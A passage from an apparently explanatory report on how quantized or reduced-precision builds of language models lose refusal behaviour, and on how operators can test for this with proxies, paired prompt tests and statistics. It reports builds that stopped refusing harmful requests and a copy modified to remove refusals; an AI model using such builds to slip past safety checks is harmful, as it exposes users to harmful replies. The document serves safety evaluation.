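Kadadekar also proposes a warning score, the Refusal Template Stability Index. Safety-trained models tend to open their refusals with a few stock phrases, and builds that lost refusals often used more varied openings and wrote longer refusals. The index combines changes in the share of the most common opening, the number of different openings, how evenly the replies are spread among them, and the length of refusals. Each change becomes a value φ between 0 and 1, and the index is the weighted sum

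w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄.

A feature gets more weight if it correlated more strongly with lost refusals in the study. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points and refusals became 68 tokens longer on average, which gave a score of 0.43. With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged 22 of the 45 rounded builds for direct safety testing, including all ten in the table.

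Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using those same 45 builds. As a check, Kadadekar left out one build at a time and recalculated the weights from the rest, and the index still caught all ten problem builds. But the features and cutoff stayed the same, and the remaining builds usually included others from the same model. The ten problem builds come from only five models, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the index would work on a new model.

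Testing every AWQ, GPTQ, "3-bit" and "2-bit" build is a much simpler rule that does equally well on this data. It would flag 23 of the 45 and also catch all ten. It has the same weakness as the index, since it was derived from the results, but it needs only the build's label.

The index also requires replies to harmful requests, so an operator who uses it still has to run a safety test and could count the refusals directly. When Kadadekar used the change in refusal rate as a screen, it caught only eight of the ten problem builds, even though a fall in refusal rate was part of their definition. The screen and the definition must have measured refusal differently.

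Two measurements inside the models, the uncertainty of the first token and the direction associated with refusal, also failed to separate the problem builds from the others. The refusal direction stayed almost unchanged in every rounded build, even those that had stopped refusing most requests.

### Can a trend predict the drop?

Researchers can predict some effects of lower precision with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs. The usual target is loss, the average prediction error whose exponential is perplexity. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) describes a version for models trained at low precision:

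loss = A/(N × f(P))^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the precision, while A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. The function f(P) approaches 1 at high precision and falls as precision drops. If f(P) is 0.5, a model with 8 billion parameters has the same predicted loss as one with 4 billion at high precision. For models rounded after training, *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) adds a separate term for the extra loss and finds that this term grows with the amount of training data.

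Even predictions of loss depend on details of training. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 1,500 rounded checkpoints and also concluded that longer training makes rounding more harmful. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that both studies confused the effect of more data with the effect of the learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. In the public model SmolLM3, rounding damage stayed fairly level for about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. The team's own small models had similar final damage whether trained on 10 billion or 100 billion tokens.

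Even a perfect forecast of loss wouldn't predict refusals, because these laws contain no term for them. Converting loss into refusals would require a second formula, and the relationship between the two varies widely between models. With a 4-bit cache, perplexity rose by about 2% to 3% in five of the models Xu and colleagues tested, but the drop in those models' refusals on AdvBench ranged from zero to 15.2%.

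The same difficulty arises with ordinary tasks. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) needed separate laws for memorising facts, applying them and reasoning, and has none for safety. It found reasoning the most sensitive to precision. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of the cases they reviewed.

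An operator could instead extrapolate the refusal losses. Xu and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B lost 0.0% of its refusals with an 8-bit cache, 0.2% with a 4-bit cache and 0.8% with a 3-bit cache. The three methods below predict the loss at 2 bits from those figures.

| Method | Refusals lost at 2 bits |
|---|---|
| Straight line against the number of bits | 0.7% |
| Straight line against the gap between rounding levels | 1.9% |
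| Fourfold growth per bit, as from 4 to 3 bits | 3.2% |
| Measured result | 91.8% |

The line against bits even predicts a smaller loss at 2 bits than the model had already shown at 3. The first three points contain almost no information about how steep the drop would be, although a more flexible curve could pass through all four afterwards. Perplexity was a better warning sign here, because it had already risen by 52% at 3 bits. But that rise didn't show how close the collapse was, since LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-72B had much larger rises at 3 bits and still kept nearly all their refusals.

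Perplexity can also rank several builds of one model badly. These are Kaya's results for four low-precision builds of Qwen2.5-3B, when the reply had already begun to comply:

| Build | Bits per weight | Perplexity rise | Change in harmful continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding, small blocks | 5.00 | 11% | +4.1 points |
| Mixed 4 and 6 bits | 4.77 | 12% | +8.0 |
| Plain rounding, larger blocks | 4.50 | 15% | +6.2 |
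| MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format | 4.25 | 30% | −0.7 |

The build with the worst perplexity was the only one that didn't become more likely to continue harmful replies. The differences among the other three could be due to chance, but the differences across all four builds were significant. An operator who chose by perplexity would have discarded the build whose behaviour had changed least.

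A good score before quantization doesn't guarantee a good score afterward either. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) produced two networks with the same architecture whose scores were similar at full precision but differed by up to 25% after quantization.

### Where capability scores do track safety

The strongest case for using a proxy comes from comparisons between full-precision models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then tested whether more capable models also did better on safety benchmarks. In the table, 1 means the capability and safety rankings match exactly and −1 means they are opposite.

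| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS, recognising moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench, giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. For those, a drop in accuracy would be a reasonable warning, because they mostly test knowledge or general competence. But more capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks or abstaining on ambiguous questions, and in this sample they were slightly worse.

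Even the high correlations come from comparing models that differ in size and training, so they don't show how one model changes when someone rounds it, which is what an operator needs to know. Rounding could make a model less likely to refuse without removing much of its knowledge, and the model would then depart from the pattern found across full-precision models. The high correlations also explain how a developer can report reassuring "safety" results for a rounded model. If the safety benchmark actually measures knowledge, it can produce the same result as the accuracy check and miss the same failures.

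### When a proxy can reject a build

A very large rise in perplexity is a good reason to reject a build, even without a safety test. One of Kaya's GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-3B failed during conversion, and its prediction error rose by 9.3 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by about 11,000. *Saying, Not Knowing* also found that perplexity clearly exposed unusable builds. In the AdvBench cache tests, every loss of more than 40% of refusals came with a large rise in perplexity.

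An operator who rejects builds for poor perplexity will reject some that kept their refusals, as LLaMA-3.1-8B did with a 3-bit cache. That mistake does little harm, because the build is poor at ordinary text anyway and the operator can choose another. A mistaken approval is worse because it puts a less safe model into use. To approve builds by perplexity alone, an operator would need evidence that every build with a serious safety loss also has poor perplexity. The Mistral-7B copy that Rath and Maliakkal pruned by half is a counterexample, since it gave far more stereotyped answers while its perplexity hardly changed.

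Measuring the total variation between the original and rounded models' next-token probabilities can rule out a change in the most probable token, but only at the positions measured. Felicio proves that the most probable token can't change unless the total variation is at least half the gap between the top two probabilities. If the original model gives refusing a probability of 0.8 and complying 0.2, the gap is 0.6, so a change requires a total variation of at least 0.3. If an operator measures a smaller value at that position, rounding hasn't changed the most probable choice there.

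A small average change in a model's token probabilities doesn't guarantee that its choices stay the same. An average total variation of 0.02 over 200 tokens adds up to 4, which is enough to flip as many as 13 choices where the top two tokens' probabilities differ by 0.6. If the 200 tokens come from an encyclopedia article, the average also puts no limit on how the model's choices change when it reads a harmful request.

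## How can a failure be caught before release?

The most reliable check is to send the same prompts to the original model and to the exact build that people will use, then compare the replies one by one. No one has shown that a measurement that takes less work can replace this test. A test with a few hundred prompts can detect a drop in refusals of about five percentage points, but detecting smaller drops takes thousands. A test that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one.

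### Testing one build

The test should use the released file, because two builds with the same label can differ. It should also run in the software that will serve users. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measured how much the software affects the decisions of two Cloudflare models, which choose one option from a fixed list. Each model answered the same 2,400 questions in every configuration. The table gives the share of decisions that changed.

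| Change | Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) | Clef (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting llama.cpp, 16 bits | 0% | 0% |
| Restarting vLLM, 16 bits | 0% | 0.17% |
| Restarting vLLM, 4 bits | 0.83% | 0.92% |
| Switching to another program, 16 bits | 0.25% to 0.33% | 0.54% to 0.67% |
| Processing eight questions at once instead of one | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.88% to 2.12% | 1.04% to 1.62% |
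| Rounding to 4 bits | 5.79% | 3.50% to 5.67% |

Software noise is small compared with the effect of 4-bit rounding, but it can be almost as large as that of 8-bit rounding. The original and the reduced build should therefore run in the same program, and the original should run twice to measure the noise. The tests should also run under the server load expected in use. The same paper cites a study by Li and colleagues in which increasing the number of users from one to 64 changed up to 3.2% of vLLM's answers.

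A nearly lossless build, usually 8-bit, gives a baseline for how many labels flip when the change is too small to matter. In Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, the 4-bit builds flipped 8% to 18.5% of labels, only about twice as many as the 8-bit builds. Without that baseline, an operator might blame 4-bit rounding for all the flips. The operator should first confirm that the 8-bit build is close to the original, since Qwen-2.5-7B lost many refusals with one 8-bit cache format.

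It also helps to test the same method at one milder and one harsher setting than the chosen one. The harsher setting can reveal a nearby collapse, such as the one in Gemma-2-9B between a 3-bit and a 2-bit cache. If the milder build does worse than the chosen one, the results are probably noisy or specific to one build, and the operator needs more data. For a context limit, the operator can test conversations that end just before and just after the software starts dropping text, each with a safety rule near the beginning.

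The prompts should include several kinds of harmful request, because a shift may appear in only one kind. Kaya would have missed one of the two 4-bit shifts if the tests had used only the forced start or only the free start.

The test should also include harmless requests. The 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift on harmful prompts, but its refusal rate on harmless requests written like jailbreaks was 8.6 percentage points lower (a comparison that Kaya had not planned in advance). The test also needs open-ended writing and, for agents, tool use, because both can get worse while refusals or task scores stay steady.

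Judges should label incoherent replies separately, and the token limit should be high enough for replies to finish. Kaya's judge disagreed with the human labels on 27.9% of the replies that hit the 128-token limit, but only 12.9% of those that ended before reaching it.

Using a second judge shows how much a result depends on the first. For Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start shift, Kaya's second automatic judge measured a rise of 11.0 points, between the main judge's figure and the much higher one from human labels. All three measurements show a rise, so that finding is fairly secure, but the size of the rise is less certain.

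People need to label only some of the replies. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies without knowing which build had written which reply. These were all the pairs in which the judge had given the two replies different labels, plus a random sample of the pairs in which it had given them the same label, weighted to represent the rest. The sample is needed because the judge may have made the same mistake on both replies.

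If a build fails, the operator can try repairing its weights or cache, but the repaired copy is a new build and must go through the whole test again.

### How many prompts?

If a reduction has no net effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test checks whether the flips are too lopsided for that. With L lost refusals and G gained ones, it calculates

(L − G)² ÷ (L + G).

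The result exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time by chance alone. In Kaya's test of Qwen2.5-3B, 101 of 562 prompts flipped, 68 towards harm and 33 away from it. The result is (68 − 33)² ÷ 101, or 12.1, which is strong evidence of a real shift. An exact version of the test, based on coin-toss probabilities, is more reliable when there are few flips. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided exact version, which tests only for a change for the worse.

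The number of prompts needed depends on the churn c and the net shift d, both written as fractions:

N = (1.96 × √c + 0.84 × √(c − d²))² ÷ d².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size d, which statisticians call 80% power. These are the approximate results:

| Share of prompts that flip | To detect a 2-point shift | 5-point shift | 10-point shift |
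|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 prompts | 155 | impossible |
| 10% | 1,960 | 310 | 75 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 630 | 155 |

The net shift can't exceed the churn, so a 10-point shift is impossible with 5% churn. Doubling the churn doubles the number of prompts needed to detect a given shift. Kaya's test had 18% churn, and its 562 prompts were almost exactly enough to detect a 5-point shift.

Testing both models on the same prompts takes far fewer prompts than giving each model its own set. Suppose the original refuses 90% of harmful requests and the reduced build refuses 85%. If one model refuses and the other doesn't on 10% of the prompts, 310 shared prompts are enough to detect the drop. Separate sets would need about 690 prompts each. A one-sided test lowers the 310 to about 245, but it can't detect a rise in needless refusals.

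A common shortcut is to choose a sample whose 95% margin of error equals the expected difference. Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026) use this shortcut as a rough guide in *Precision on Demand* and estimate that detecting a difference of about 4.3 points with 26% churn takes 532 problems. A sample of that size has only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference. The formula above gives about 1,080 problems for an 80% chance.

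An operator who runs 20 tests at the 5% level should expect one false alarm if nothing has changed. Kaya used Holm's correction to address this. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next smallest with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This makes false alarms rarer but requires larger samples for the same power.

### When a test finds nothing

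If a build refuses all of 300 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the probability of seeing no failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. In general, N prompts without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/N with about 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. This holds only for requests like those in the test, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for a wording that works.

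A non-significant difference is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose a build stops refusing six of 100 prompts and starts refusing three others. The net loss of three percentage points is far from significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 7.9 points to a gain of 1.9. The true loss could therefore be larger than the operator would accept.

An equivalence test requires evidence that any change is acceptably small. The operator chooses a margin, the largest acceptable change, and the build passes only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within it. Kaya used a margin of 5 points either way and a 90% interval, which corresponds to a 5% test on each side. For 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, in replies that had already begun to comply, the interval from the automatic judge's labels was −3.0 to +3.0 points, so the build passed. The interval from human labels was −9.1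 to +10.7 points, too wide to pass. Neither set of labels showed a significant change.

If there is truly no shift, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

N = 8.56 × c ÷ m²,

where m is the equivalence margin. With 10% churn, a 5-point margin takes about 340 prompts and a 2-point margin about 2,140.

A margin of five percentage points can be too wide. If the original model fails on 1% of harmful requests, a build that fails on nearly 6% would still be within the margin.

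### Cheaper early signals

Four methods could help an operator decide where to look first.

| Method | What it needs | How researchers tested it | Tried on unseen models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | The original's scores, and the typical rounding error of the build | New problems and a second dataset, mostly with reward models | Only after measuring each new model's own error |
| Measured churn | Decisions by both models on 200 to 500 problems | New problems, with reward models | No, because every build needs its own count |
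| Danger-recognition readings | Access to internal values, and a fixed word list | Six models at three precisions | No |
| Extra precision at uncertain tokens | 8-bit weights, and software that can switch precision | One small model on one maths test | No |

None of these studies predicted a loss of refusals in a model that was not used to develop the method. Kadadekar's refusal-template index has not done so either.

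Measured churn is the better guide if the sample resembles real use, and margins are better if it doesn't. Shewale and colleagues used the churn rate from ordinary comparisons to predict churn on problems designed to mislead, and the prediction was off by 3.40 points on average. The margin formula, fitted to the same comparisons, was off by 0.59 points. The margin results also held in a second family of reward models, where about 96% to 98% of flips had margins below twice the typical error.

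Neither signal predicts the direction of the flips. The average shift in margins on ordinary comparisons didn't reliably predict whether rounding would make a model easier or harder to mislead on the trap problems.

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal state, before it writes anything, to estimate which words it is likely to use in its reply, and counts those on a list of 170 safety words. It compares the counts for 313 harmful prompts with those for 320 harmless prompts that sound alarming. The score is the probability that a random harmful prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The normal Qwen3-4B scored 0.973, while a copy modified to remove its tendency to refuse scored 0.593.

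The evidence that this method can catch damage from rounding is much weaker. At 4 bits, the safety score fell by 0.041 in Qwen3-1.7B, and a combined score that also covers signs of compliance fell in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. But harmful replies didn't increase in any of the three, and in Qwen3-1.7B they fell from 20.4% to 18.8%. The largest increase in harmful replies in the study was 2.9 points, in an 8-bit build of a safety-tuned Qwen3-4B whose safety score hardly moved, and that could be chance. None of the rounded builds clearly lost its safety behaviour, so the study doesn't test whether the method would catch such a loss. Prosvirnin and colleagues warn that passing the check doesn't certify a model as safe.

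Raising precision when a model is uncertain about the next token can prevent changes in its choice, rather than detect them. Khan and colleagues stored Qwen3-0.6B's weights at 8 bits but computed each token with only the top 4 bits. If the two most probable tokens were close, they repeated the step with all 8. In a simulation over 36,724 tokens, using 4 bits instead of 8 changed the chosen token 3.79% of the time. Repeating about 15% of the steps caught 94% of those changes.

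The model solved 64.0% of 150 maths problems at 8 bits, 55.3% at 4 bits and 66.0% with this rule. The sample is too small to show whether the rule or the 8-bit model is better. The team didn't test refusals or carry out its planned test on a larger model.

Khan and colleagues also compare their rule with speculative decoding, which may be more useful for safety. The 4-bit version drafts several tokens, and the 8-bit version checks them and replaces the first one that differs from its own choice. Under greedy decoding, the output matches the 8-bit model's, so an operator could rely on safety tests of that model if the software implements the check correctly. They estimate that this method would read 84.5% as much weight data as running the 8-bit model alone, slightly less than their own rule would.

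Early signals can also narrow down which builds need a full test. *Predict Before You Deploy* (2026) used six builds of a robot-control model to set two cutoffs on how far a build's outputs departed from the original's. The researchers then applied the cutoffs to 20 new builds, accepting eight, rejecting six and leaving six for direct trials. Each of the six rejected builds failed all 100 trials. The new builds came from the same model as the first six, so this wasn't a test on an unseen model either. For refusals, it would be safer to use such a screen only to reject builds and to test the rest directly.

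### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, has rules for models that resemble one already assessed. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The chairs who drafted the chapter say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 providers, so many of the people who round the weights of open models and republish them are probably outside it.

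A provider can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for a given risk, if it meets three conditions:

- The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on quick capability benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The provider knows of no difference in the model's abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

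The reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment, and the provider must allow a safety margin for measurement error. A model that qualifies for every relevant risk doesn't need independent outside evaluation, report updates every six months or a published summary. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that shows its largest model, Opus, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet.

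This approach makes sense for risks that depend on ability, such as help with building weapons, because a less capable model can usually do less harm. But a rounded copy will nearly always meet the benchmark condition, even if it has lost many refusals. The third condition should exclude such a copy, but it depends on what the provider knows or could foresee, and a provider that never tested the copy's refusals might not know of any difference.

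Other parts of the Code favour testing reduced versions. One recital states that assessments should consider the computing resources available when the model runs, because they can affect how well safeguards work. The Code's definition of a model includes widely used versions, and evaluations have to match the expected conditions of use. A provider also has to update its report if the model's tendencies change enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. The Code lists an increase in computing power at run time as an example of such a change, but not a decrease. None of these provisions requires separate results for each precision or reasoning level.

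### What developers publish and what users can check

Little public evidence shows that developers report safety results by precision or effort level. The Code doesn't require this breakdown in published summaries, which need only describe assessment results at a high level. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which covers eight developers, records some variation in computing power during cybersecurity and weapons evaluations. Such tests are meant to find the most a model can do with extra resources, so they don't show whether its safeguards weaken when resources are reduced.

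Some publishers of rounded copies report how often a copy gives the same answer as the original. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* cites TurinTech's figures for the 27-billion-parameter Clef model. Over 2,000 decisions, the 8-bit copy matched the original about 99% of the time and the 4-bit copy 96.9% of the time. These decisions were not safety tests, but publishers could report refusals in the same way.

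Users of a hosted open model can make a similar comparison by running the published weights as a reference, sending the same prompts to both copies with random sampling turned off, and counting the differences. They should also send the prompts to the hosted service twice to measure its noise. If that noise were as low as for the Clef models, at most about 5 of 500 decisions would differ by chance, while about 18 to 29 would differ if the service were running a 4-bit copy. With an 8-bit copy, only about 4 to 11 would differ, so this test could miss it. Chat replies vary much more than fixed choices, so testing them would require a larger sample.

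A different system prompt or chat template could cause a difference even if the service doesn't use fewer bits. A hosted copy that matches closely on ordinary prompts may still fail to refuse harmful requests. Checking this takes a direct test, which some services' terms may restrict.

Users of a closed model have no original version to compare it with. They can save its replies to a fixed set of prompts and rerun those prompts regularly, which may show that something has changed but not what. They would miss any change in behaviour from before the first run.
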